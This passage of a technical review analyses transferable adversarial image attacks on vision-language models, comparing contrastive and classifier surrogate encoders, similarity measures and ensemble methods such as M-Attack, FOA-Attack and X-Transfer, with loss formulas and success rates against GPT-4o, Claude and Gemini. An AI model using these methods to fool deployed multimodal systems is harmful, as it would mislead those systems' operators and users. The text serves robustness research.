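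Hu and colleagues also noticed that one altered image often produced the same mistake across models, typically the detection of a person who wasn't there. They interpreted this as a sign of shared semantics, but noted that "person" is the most frequent category in the detectors' training data, which would make it a likely error.

### Same architecture, different pretraining

The appendix reports results for seven segmentation models as victims, with the attack fixed and the surrogate varied. The contrastive encoders were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and the classifiers on ImageNet. The last column gives results for the contrastive ConvNeXt-L after further training as an ImageNet classifier. The values are mIoU on altered images, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

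| Victim and encoder | Unaltered | Contrastive ViT-B | Classifier ViT-B | Contrastive ConvNeXt-L | Classifier ConvNeXt-L | Contrastive ConvNeXt-L, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B | 46.2 | 4.2 | 24.4 | 23.3 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-L | 50.4 | 22.4 | 36.9 | 32.1 | 42.8 | 28.7 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-B | 46.2 | 11.6 | 25.5 | 4.4 | 19.4 | 3.8 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-L | 49.6 | 22.5 | 35.5 | 5.7 | 29.3 | 5.1 |
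| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 54.9 | 13.3 | 33.6 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 6.4 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50×64 | 60.5 | 30.9 | 49.6 | 7.1 | 31.9 | 8.5 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 63.2 | 34.4 | 52.4 | 0.6 | 40.4 | 1.6 |
| **Mean drop** | | **33.1** | **16.2** | **41.8** | **21.9** | **42.2** |

Adversarial images made with the contrastive encoder lowered scores more than those made with the classifier in all 14 comparisons, and their mean drop was about twice as large. The mean drops in the bottom row can be calculated from the scores above them.

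The gap remains when we exclude victims that might share a surrogate's encoder. Without the three ConvNeXt victims, the two ConvNeXt surrogates cause mean drops of 36.0 and 20.8 points. Without the two transformer victims, the two ViT-B surrogates cause mean drops of 32.4 and 15.6 points. A matched encoder would explain the score of 0.6 on the last victim, FC-CLIP, which keeps its CLIP encoder frozen. That encoder may well be the same network as the contrastive ConvNeXt-L surrogate.

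The surrogate's architecture also matters. Against CAT-Seg with a ViT-B, the contrastive ViT-B left the victim with a score of 4.2. Changing the surrogate's pretraining raised that score to 24.4, and changing its architecture instead raised it to 23.3, so either mismatch weakened the attack about as much. Against FC-CLIP with the large ResNet, an ImageNet ConvNeXt-L (31.9) did nearly as well as a contrastive ViT-B (30.9), although the ConvNeXt-L is also the larger model.

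The fine-tuned encoder finished its training as an ImageNet classifier, but it transfers about as well as the contrastive encoder it came from, and far better than the classifier that never saw LAION. Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can make CLIP an even stronger surrogate, but the gain is small and appears only against CAT-Seg and SED. Fine-tuning made the attack slightly weaker against all three versions of FC-CLIP, perhaps because it moves the surrogate away from the original CLIP weights, which FC-CLIP still contains.

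This column rules out the simple explanation that training on labels makes an encoder a worse surrogate, since fine-tuning on labels after contrastive pretraining did no harm. But the fine-tuning started from contrastive weights and may have barely changed most of them, so the column doesn't show what the same network would have learned from LAION images with labels from the start.

### How much of the gap comes from the attack

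Twice the damage sounds like a property of the encoders. It is partly a property of the loss. Hu and colleagues ran the same two ViT-B surrogates with an older feature loss, which increases the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between clean and altered features instead of the angle between them. The mean drops over the same seven victims were:

| Surrogate | Patch-wise cosine loss | Distance loss |
|---|---|---|
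| Contrastive ViT-B | 33.1 | 10.7 |
| Classifier ViT-B | 16.2 | 8.6 |

With the distance loss, the contrastive encoder's advantage shrinks from 17 points to 2, and the classifier is slightly better against two of the seven victim models. Results from this attack alone would have suggested that the pretraining objective hardly matters.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training losses. CLIP's loss does not depend on the length of the final vectors, so what the encoder has learned about an image should lie in their direction. A classifier's loss multiplies the features by a category's vector, and a longer feature vector gives a higher score, so length carries information too. An attack on directions therefore suits CLIP better than a classifier. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because neither loss acts directly on the intermediate layers, which the attack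 also uses.

Other choices matter about as much as the pretraining does. When the attack on the contrastive ViT-B disturbed only the summary vectors, the mean drop was 14.3 points, less than the full attack achieved with the classifier. Without the random resizing, the contrastive ConvNeXt-L caused a drop of 21.3 points instead of 41.8, which is roughly what the ImageNet classifier achieved with resizing. (The corresponding figures for the ViT-B are not usable. Six of its seven scores without resizing are identical to those in another test, of an attack on the last layer alone, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.)

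### Two causes that changed together

The main limit of the comparison is easiest to see in a grid of mean drops, with the ViT-B first and the ConvNeXt-L second.

| Objective | Web images with captions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 33.1 and 41.8 | Not tested |
| Classification | Not tested | 16.2 and 21.9 |

The two filled cells differ in objective, data and training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Hu and colleagues likewise suggest that web-scale data, the objective of matching images with text, and the training configuration combine to make the contrastive encoders good surrogates.

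One possible explanation for the difference in transfer is the pretraining objective. An encoder trained to pick the right caption out of thousands would learn to rely on certain faint patterns in an image, and so would another encoder trained on the same task. An ImageNet classifier wouldn't need many of these patterns. Li and colleagues' 2023 experiments give this explanation some support, since attacks transferred poorly between encoders trained on the same images with different objectives.

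The other possible explanation is the training data. Web images include printed words, logos, screenshots, drawings and product photographs, which are rare in ImageNet. If fragile features are real patterns in the training images, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, then two encoders trained on web images will share patterns that an ImageNet model could not have learned. If this explanation is right, a self-supervised encoder trained on web images without captions would also be a good surrogate.

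Replacing CLIP with a DINO encoder trained on the same web images gives a vision-language model some protection against CLIP-based attacks if transfer depends on a shared pretraining objective, but much less if it depends on shared training data.

Every victim also contains CLIP, so the contrastive surrogate might transfer better because it is a good surrogate in general, or only because it resembles these victims. Filling the empty cells would not settle which. The order could reverse against systems built on ImageNet classifiers, as it did in MF-CLIP's comparison between unmodified CLIP and ImageNet models.

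### Measuring how alike two encoders are

If transfer depends on how similar the surrogate's representations are to the target's, one could try to measure that similarity directly. The usual tool is centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced it for neural networks, and O-Attack (2026) also uses it.

The calculation starts by running the same n images through both encoders. The first encoder gives a matrix X with one row per image, and the second gives a matrix Y. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are then tables of similarities between every pair of images. CKA subtracts the averages of the rows and columns and compares what remains:

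$$\bar K = HKH,\quad \bar L = HLH,\quad H = I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,\qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Because the tables hold only relations between images, rotating all of one encoder's vectors or doubling their length doesn't change the score. The two encoders' vectors can also have different numbers of entries.

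Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, used CKA to measure the similarity of representations between every pair of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They grouped the models by objective, training data, architecture and size. The models trained on images with text were the most alike, whatever their architecture. On a map that placed similar models close together, all the image-text models and most self-supervised ones formed their own clusters. The models did not obviously cluster by architecture or size.

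The title refers to whether similarities between models hold from one set of images to another. To measure this, Ciernik and colleagues listed the similarity of every pair of models on one dataset, did the same on a second dataset, and correlated the two lists. The average correlation was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest for pairs that combined an image-text model with a classifier. The similarity of CLIP and an ImageNet classifier on photographs of flowers is therefore weak evidence of how similar they are on medical scans.

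This seems to show that the objective matters more than the data, but the two are again confounded. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, no image-text model had trained on ImageNet, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet was a classifier. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may distort the analysis. They found that the amount of data had little effect on the consistency of similarities. They add that this holds for models with large and diverse training sets, and that less diverse data did make a difference.

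Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, came to a rather different view. They argue that networks with different objectives and different data are converging on one way of representing the world. Instead of CKA, they used nearest neighbours. For each image, find the k images that encoder f places closest to it, do the same for encoder g, and count the overlap:

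$$m(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^f(i)\cap N_k^g(i)|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. One reason Huh and colleagues offer is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so capable models have fewer ways to differ.

This suggests that the LAION result may be due to the encoders' general capability rather than to the objective or the data as such. Perhaps the contrastive encoders are more capable over a wide range of images, and capable encoders resemble those inside the victim models. If so, a strong DINO model should work well too.

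Researchers disagree about how far to trust the convergence itself. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports their view that some of the apparent alignment may reflect chance correlations, which have increasing opportunity to occur. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models that did well on ImageNet with quite dissimilar representations, but no such pairs on sets of images from a single domain, such as flowers.

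### What similarity says about transfer

In one extreme case, similarity guarantees transfer. Suppose that encoder g outputs the same vectors as f, only rotated and rescaled, so that $g(x) = cRf(x)$ for every possible image. A rotation leaves angles alone, so

$$\cos\big(g(x+\delta),g(x)\big) = \cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)$$

and an attack on the final cosine works exactly as well on g as on f.

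CKA compares two encoders on a sample of ordinary photographs, not on every possible image, so it can miss differences in how they respond to adversarial images. The two-pixel encoders from earlier in this report illustrate the problem. Both output the sum of the pixels and their difference, but the first multiplies the difference by ten, and an attack on it hardly changed the second's output.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be nearly equal, as they are in these four two-pixel images: two dark ones, (0.405, 0.395) and (0.395, 0.405), and two bright ones, (0.605, 0.595) and (0.595, 0.605). The images differ mostly in brightness, which both encoders record in the same way, so the encoders' CKA on these images is 0.97. The attack still does not transfer. It exploits a tenfold factor in a direction along which ordinary images barely vary, so that factor has little effect on CKA.

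Adversarial images can also transfer between encoders with a low CKA. The two encoders may represent photographs quite differently but both respond too strongly to the same faint pattern.

A high similarity score therefore makes transfer more plausible, but the surrogate still has to be tested in an actual attack. Ciernik and colleagues and Huh and colleagues studied representations rather than attacks, so their results can only indirectly support the idea that models share weaknesses.

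Huh and colleagues measured how well CLIP encoders align with language models on captioned photographs, and found that alignment fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet. In the attacks by Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning on ImageNet left transfer almost unchanged. These results don't contradict each other, because an encoder can become less like a language model without becoming less like a victim's image encoder. But someone who had only the alignment score might well have predicted a weaker surrogate, so these results from real models are a small warning against using that score alone to predict transfer.

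### Encoders that could separate the causes

Separating the effect of the pretraining objective from that of the data requires encoders that differ in one and share the other. Two research groups have since trained such encoders to study why vision-language models work better with CLIP than with DINO. That comparison has the same confound, because CLIP is usually trained on far more data. The groups' main experiments measure the models' ability, not their vulnerability to attacks.

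Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO with the same ViT-B/16 architecture on the same 10 million web images, for the same number of passes. CLIP also received the captions. The encoders reached similar linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

CLIP was, however, far better than DINO at telling car models apart (74.7% to 54.1%). When Liu, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of images on which the encoders disagreed, CLIP tended to group images that showed the same kind of object or the same printed words, while DINO grouped those with similar colours and styles. So the objective changes what an encoder retains even when both encoders are trained on the same images. If a good surrogate is one that clearly separates similar categories, as MF-CLIP proposes, the CLIP encoder should also be the better surrogate,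 though this is a prediction rather than a result.

The same group built each encoder into a copy of LLaVA-1.5 and trained both copies identically. The CLIP version scored 47.5% on reading text in images, compared with 40.0% for the other version, and the two were close on most other tasks. The two models can serve as victims with known encoders, only one of which is CLIP, and each has a matching surrogate.

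Attacking each encoder and testing the images on both copies of LLaVA would be a flawed comparison, because the CLIP surrogate is the exact encoder inside one of the victims. A win there would show only that matched encoders work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a variant with SigLIP's loss on the same images, which would avoid this problem. If the SigLIP variant and DINO both attack the LLaVA that contains CLIP, neither surrogate is matched to the victim, both were trained on the same images, and only the SigLIP variant shares the victim's type of objective. A clear lead for the SigLIP variant would be good evidence that the objective affects transfer, though only for encoders trained on 10 million images, a small fraction of the number used to train the encoders in current systems.

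*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three families of encoders at a larger scale, all trained on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data. The CLIP encoders also used the captions. The Web-DINO encoders, trained with the DINOv2 method, and the Web-MAE encoders, trained with MAE, used only the images. The CLIP and Web-DINO encoders range from 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the Web-MAE encoders from 1 to 5 billion.

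The data seems to matter more here than in the smaller study. At 2 billion parameters, CLIP still led Web-DINO in answering questions about images, with an average score of 53.0 against 50.8, but Web-DINO could overtake it from 5 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on only the images that contained charts, tables or documents, about 1.3% of the total. Its score on reading text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model trained on all the images, so for this ability the choice of images made up for the lack of captions.

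They also repeated the nearest-neighbour comparison between encoders and language models. The Web-DINO encoder, trained on web data, aligned better with language models than the original DINOv2 did, and training on more images raised the alignment further. If better alignment also means more shared weaknesses, which remains an assumption, then training on web data makes even a caption-free encoder's weaknesses more like those of the encoders inside vision-language models.

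Fan and colleagues also trained some DINO encoders on ImageNet, which makes their collection close to ideal for a transfer test. The victim could be one of their vision-language models with a CLIP encoder. The surrogates could all be of one other size, so that the CLIP surrogate is not a matched encoder. Comparing the web-trained DINO with the ImageNet-trained one would show the effect of the data, and comparing the web-trained DINO with the CLIP trained on the same images would show the effect of the objective.

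Such a test would have to include more than one attack loss. Otherwise, a difference caused by a loss that happens to suit CLIP better than DINO could look like an effect of pretraining.

Another approach keeps the contrastive objective and varies the data. Radford and colleagues used a private collection, and other groups have trained contrastive encoders on LAION, MetaCLIP, DataComp or Google's WebLI. If shared data drives transfer, adversarial images made with an encoder trained on the victim's collection should transfer better than those made with an encoder that has the same architecture and loss but was trained on a different collection.

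Hu and colleagues tested a version of FC-CLIP that uses a ResNet-50×64, an architecture from OpenAI's original CLIP release, so its encoder was probably trained on OpenAI's private dataset, not LAION. Adversarial images made with the LAION-trained ConvNeXt-L still cut this version's score from 60.5 to 7.1. The surrogate and the victim therefore probably don't need the same training images.

That doesn't rule out the data as a cause, because both collections come from the web and probably contain many similar or identical pictures. A better test would be to train one contrastive encoder on web images and another on captioned images of a very different kind, such as satellite photographs. The second encoder might still be a poor surrogate simply because it had never learned to recognise everyday objects such as dogs.

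## 2025: larger ensembles of contrastive encoders

In 2016, crafting adversarial images against four classifiers instead of one raised the success rate of targeted attacks on a ResNet-152 from 4% to 38%. By 2025, developers had released dozens of contrastive encoders, which differ in size, architecture and training data but are all trained to match images with text. Attackers could therefore test how much transfer improves when they add more encoders of this kind.

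### Success against the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, started with classifiers. (They are not the group behind the 2016 experiments.) They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers of many architectures, drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 from them, and ran a targeted attack with a budget of 8/255 on classifiers outside the collection. The success rate roughly followed

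$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where T is the number of surrogates, C is the success rate with one surrogate, and α is the slope, which differs between victims. If the logarithm has base 2, α is the gain from each doubling.

For a hypothetical victim with C = 10% and α = 8 points, two surrogates give 18%, four give 26%, and 64 give 58%. The second surrogate adds 8 points, but the 64th adds only $8\log_2(64/63)$, or about 0.2 points, for roughly the same extra computation. The line would reach 100% at about 2,400 surrogates, so it must flatten before then.

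The fit is decent but not close. Its mean squared errors are between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a scale where full success is 1, so it is typically off by 5 to 6 percentage points. A curve that flattens slowly could fit the data about as well.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the surrogates are independent draws from the same population of models as the victim, the extra loss from optimising on T surrogates, instead of on the whole population, shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Success would then level off much sooner than the logarithm does. But the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, so they are not really independent, and Liu and colleagues use the theorem only as motivation.

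Adding surrogates can also make their gradients partly cancel. If T gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to each other, which is close to what the 2016 study found for pairs of classifiers, their average is $1/\sqrt{T}$ as long as each gradient, or an eighth as long with 64 surrogates. The scaling study found this cancellation in an attack that simply averages the gradients. The logarithmic trend appeared only with optimisers that look for directions on which the surrogates agree.

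The adversarial images made with classifiers also transferred to three vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. Success was low when the ensemble was small and rose with T, at quite different rates for the three models. Success remained lower than on classifiers, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to multimodal training, which they say makes models more robust. A simpler explanation is that the encoders in these models were trained with a different objective and different data from the surrogates, but the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

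They then switched to 12 contrastive encoders, trained on four different collections of captioned images, and to a feature loss that moves each encoder's output for the adversarial image towards its output for a picture of the target. The target was a cat, a car, a ship, a deer or a bird, and an attack succeeded if the victim's description mentioned it. The table averages the results for the five targets.

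| Victim | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44% | 84% |

Doubling the budget roughly doubled the success rate for most victim models. Success also varied by target. At the larger budget, GPT-4o mentioned a cat for 99% of the images with a cat as the target, but a car for only 52% of those with a car as the target. The success criterion is lenient, because a description that mentions the target counts even if it also calls the image noisy or distorted.

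### A pool of up to 64 contrastive encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, took on a harder problem. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. X-Transfer computes one universal perturbation that has to work on any image, including images from datasets that the attacker never used. Its untargeted version minimises

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)$$

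This is the feature loss from earlier in this report, averaged over many images x and over k encoders. The budget was 12/255.

Running 64 encoders at every step is expensive, so X-Transfer keeps a pool of N encoders and uses only k of them at a time. It picks the k encoders with the highest value of

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the cosine between encoder i's outputs for clean and altered images, so it is high when the perturbation does not yet fool that encoder. The second term is large for encoders that the attack has rarely picked. Here $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has picked encoder i, and n is the total number of picks.

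For example, suppose that after 400 picks, encoder A averages 0.9 over 100 picks and encoder B averages 0.5 over 10. A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.59, so the attack tries B again, although B already looks easier to fool. If B still averages 0.5 after 50 picks, its score is about 0.99 and the attack goes back to A.

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine CLIP-type encoders and four vision-language models (OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2). They kept all of these victims' encoders out of the pool. They define success as the share of the victim's normal score that the attack removes. In the table, the column for CLIP encoders averages results over eight classification datasets. The other columns average the published results for the four vision-language models on MSCOCO captioning and two visual question-answering datasets.

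| Pool size N | Picked per step k | CLIP encoders, classification | Captions | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% | 26.0% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 32.2% | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 37.2% | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 43.9% | 32.8% | 38.3% |

On classification, the first four doublings of the pool added an average of 5.2 points each, but the fifth added only 4.4 and the sixth only 2.0. Captions, by contrast, got steadily worse as the pool grew. On question answering, the last doubling added nothing on OK-VQA and slightly weakened the attack on VizWiz.

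The larger pools also differ in which encoders they contain and in how many the attack picks per step, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of encoders. The number picked per step probably matters little. With the pool of 16, using one encoder per step did nearly as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a GPU instead of 8. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a similar result for image classifiers, where using three of four surrogates per step matched using all four, with an average success rate of 45.2% over eight victims.

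With 16 encoders, picking at random gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the selection rule. Most of the 20.8-point improvement over a single encoder therefore comes from having a varied pool rather than from the rule.

Transformer surrogates transferred to both transformer and convolutional victims, while ResNet surrogates transferred poorly to transformers. ViT-B encoders transferred somewhat better than the rest, but no single architecture transferred nearly as well as the full pool. The ten encoders that the rule picked most often from the pool of 64 were mainly transformers, trained on data from several collections, including MetaCLIP and DataComp.

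Huang and colleagues conclude that variety in the training data helps transfer. That is plausible, but how often the selection rule picks each encoder is weak evidence for it. The rule favours encoders that are hard to fool, and an encoder's size can also make it hard to fool. A direct test would compare two pools of encoders with the same architectures, one trained on a single dataset and the other on several.

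The evidence that training data shapes the perturbation itself is stronger. Universal perturbations from ordinary CLIP encoders often look like buildings mixed with meaningless text, while those from CLIP encoders trained on remote-sensing data look like remote-sensing imagery. Both kinds of encoder have the same objective, so the objective cannot explain the difference. This does not show whether the remote-sensing perturbations transfer worse to ordinary vision-language models.

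The Meta-UAP baseline complicates the case for contrastive surrogates. This universal attack was designed for image classifiers, but it reached 50.8% against the nine CLIP encoders, compared with 48.4% for X-Transfer's own loss with a single CLIP encoder and 51.6% for the best earlier attack designed for CLIP. In the 2024 comparison by Hu and colleagues, a contrastive surrogate did about twice as much damage as a classifier of the same architecture. The two results are compatible because Meta-UAP used several surrogates and a different loss, but they suggest that a good attack on classifiers can make up for a contrastive surrogate's advantage.

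### Three encoders and a more elaborate loss

Other groups kept the ensemble small and worked on the loss. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined failed targeted attacks on commercial models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The perturbations resembled uniform noise, and about a fifth of the victim models' answers were vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

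Their method, M-Attack, crops a random part of the altered image at every step, enlarges it to full size, and moves its vector towards that of the target picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(\text{crop}(x+\delta)\big),\ f_j\big(\text{crop}(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big)$$

Any crop may have to resemble the target, so the attack cannot rely on a pattern that works only on the whole image. M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders: a ViT-B/32, a ViT-B/16 and a much larger ViT-g/14 trained on LAION. Without random crops of the altered image, most attacks failed. Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40%.

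With a budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. A language model scores from 0 to 1 how similar the victim's description of the altered image is to its description of the target, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. The success rates depend heavily on this threshold. On a set of 1,000 images, the rate against GPT-4o was 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 61% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.8.

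The victim models are old now, but the approach still works. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that M-Attack's successor succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on 53% of images.

When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed one encoder at a time, the results depended on the victim:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
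| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

(Claude's rate with all three is 26% here and 29% above because the main test used a step size tuned for Claude.)

Removing the ViT-B/32 from the ensemble hardly affected the attack on GPT-4o, but the attack on Claude almost stopped working. An encoder's contribution therefore depends on the victim model, which a count of surrogates doesn't capture. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to patch size, with small patches giving fine detail and large ones preserving the overall structure. But the ViT-g/14 is also the largest of the three encoders, so its size or its training data could explain its contribution equally well.

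They also replaced one of the CLIP encoders with BLIP-2, which improved transfer to GPT-4o and Gemini but reduced it to Claude. BLIP-2 itself contains a CLIP-type image encoder, so the swap changed the ensemble less than it might seem.

FOA-Attack, from Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, uses the same three types of encoder and adds a second term to the loss:

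$$\mathcal{L} = 1-\cos(X,Y) + \eta\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}\,\pi_{ab}$$

X and Y are the summary vectors of the altered image and the target. For the second term, the attack sorts each image's patch vectors into a few clusters. $C_{ab}$ is one minus the cosine between cluster a of the altered image and cluster b of the target, and $\pi_{ab}$ is the amount of cluster a that the attack matches with cluster b. The attack chooses the matching that minimizes the sum of $\pi_{ab}C_{ab}$ over all pairs of clusters, which is an optimal transport problem.

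Suppose the target image shows a cat on a sofa and has one cluster for each. The altered image's first cluster has a mismatch of 0.2 with the cat and 0.9 with the sofa, and its second has a mismatch of 0.8 with the cat and 0.3 with the sofa. The attack pairs the first cluster with the cat and the second with the sofa, because the total mismatch is then 0.5, compared with 1.7 for the opposite pairing. It then changes the pixels to reduce the mismatch of the chosen pairing further.

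Jia and colleagues compared both methods on 1,000 images, with a success threshold of 0.5. The single-encoder columns show results for AttackVLM, the 2023 attack that compares only summary vectors.

| Victim | ViT-B/16 alone | ViT-B/32 alone | ViT-g/14 alone | M-Attack, three encoders | FOA-Attack, three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.4% | 11.3% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 79.6% |
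| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.7% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 52.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 5.3% | 39.7% | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.0% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 11.9% |

The ViT-B/32 is again the most useful surrogate against Claude and the least useful against GPT-4o, so that pattern seems to be real.

The size of the ensemble's lead is less certain because the results for AttackVLM with the ViT-g/14 against GPT-4o are hard to reconcile. Li, Zhao and colleagues had measured only 2%, despite using a more lenient threshold, while Jia and colleagues report 39.7%. In a separate test in the FOA-Attack paper, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords for just 7% of AttackVLM's images. The ensembles also used a better loss than the single encoders, so M-Attack's own ablation is the fairer measure of what the extra encoders contribute.

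An ensemble with a poorly suited attack can fail almost completely. The ensemble attack that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard succeeded on only 0.5% of images against GPT-4o in the same test. The scaling study used the same optimiser with 12 CLIP encoders and reached 86%. The extra encoders may account for part of the gap, but getting GPT-4o to mention a cat, as in the scaling study, is also much easier than making it describe one particular photograph.

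Some of FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack comes from a second attempt. FOA-Attack starts with three clusters and reruns with five if that fails. On 100 images against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 73, while FOA-Attack succeeded on 76 with one attempt and 81 with both. A second attempt would probably help M-Attack as well.

FOA-Attack also weights its surrogates. At each step it divides encoder i's current loss by its previous loss to get a ratio $S_i$, and with t encoders it sets the weight to

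$$w_i = t\,\frac{e^{S_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

An encoder whose loss falls quickly has a low ratio and so gets less weight, which is meant to stop the attack from concentrating on the easiest encoder. With the default setting, τ = 1, the weights barely change. If the losses of three encoders fall by 10%, 2% and 1% in one step, their weights are 0.94, 1.02 and 1.03. Removing the weighting lowered success from 81% to 79% against GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% against Claude 3.5, a difference of two or three images out of 100.

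The direction of the weighting may not matter much either. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method that also allows encoders trained without text. This version uses nearly the opposite rule, giving more weight to the encoders on which similarity to the target is rising fastest.

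VCP-Attack, presented at CVPR 2026, combines a new loss with a larger ensemble. It uses up to 50 reference pictures of the target, rather than one, and 50 of the original subject. It moves the altered image towards the target pictures and away from those of the original subject, comparing them only along the directions in which each encoder's vectors vary most. Its eight surrogates are all CLIP-type encoders, mostly large, trained on several different datasets.

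Against seven open vision-language models, VCP-Attack had an average success rate of 87.6% with four surrogates, 92.9% with six and 94.2% with eight. M-Attack averaged 71.9%. For both attacks, a caption only had to be closer to the target than to the original subject to count as a success. With four encoders, VCP-Attack leads M-Attack by about 16 points, while the last four encoders added less than 7, so the loss and the choice of encoders probably matter more than those extra encoders. The extra encoders also raised the computing time for 1,000 images from 20 hours to 57.

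### Why each further encoder should add less

A small calculation shows why an ensemble from one family should run into diminishing returns. Suppose that each surrogate recommends a change to the image that consists of a part that also works on the victim and an error of its own. Averaging k surrogates keeps the useful part and reduces the errors. If every error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

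$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. The table shows the remaining variance for three invented values of ρ.

| Surrogates k | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

With ρ = 0.6, four surrogates achieve most of what 64 do. Contrastive encoders are not independent. For the eight surrogates of VCP-Attack, the ten main patterns of variation over the same 1,000 images had an average overlap of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for random patterns. But this overlap describes how the encoders arrange ordinary images, so it is not an estimate of ρ.

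The measured curves flatten more slowly than those in this illustration, where going from 16 to 64 surrogates gives only 5% of the total improvement between 1 and 64, whatever the value of ρ. For X-Transfer, the same increase gave 24% of the improvement on classification and 47% on captions. It would give a third if performance rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates.

One reason is that the success rate need not change in proportion to the variance. Each image has its own threshold, and a small reduction in error can push many images over theirs at once. Another is that ρ may change as the pool grows, because the added encoders may have new sizes and training collections, which make their errors differ more from those of the existing encoders. The classifiers in the scaling study also had very different architectures. So the curves are evidence of diminishing returns for each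 added model, but they don't show that the gains stop at 64 contrastive encoders.

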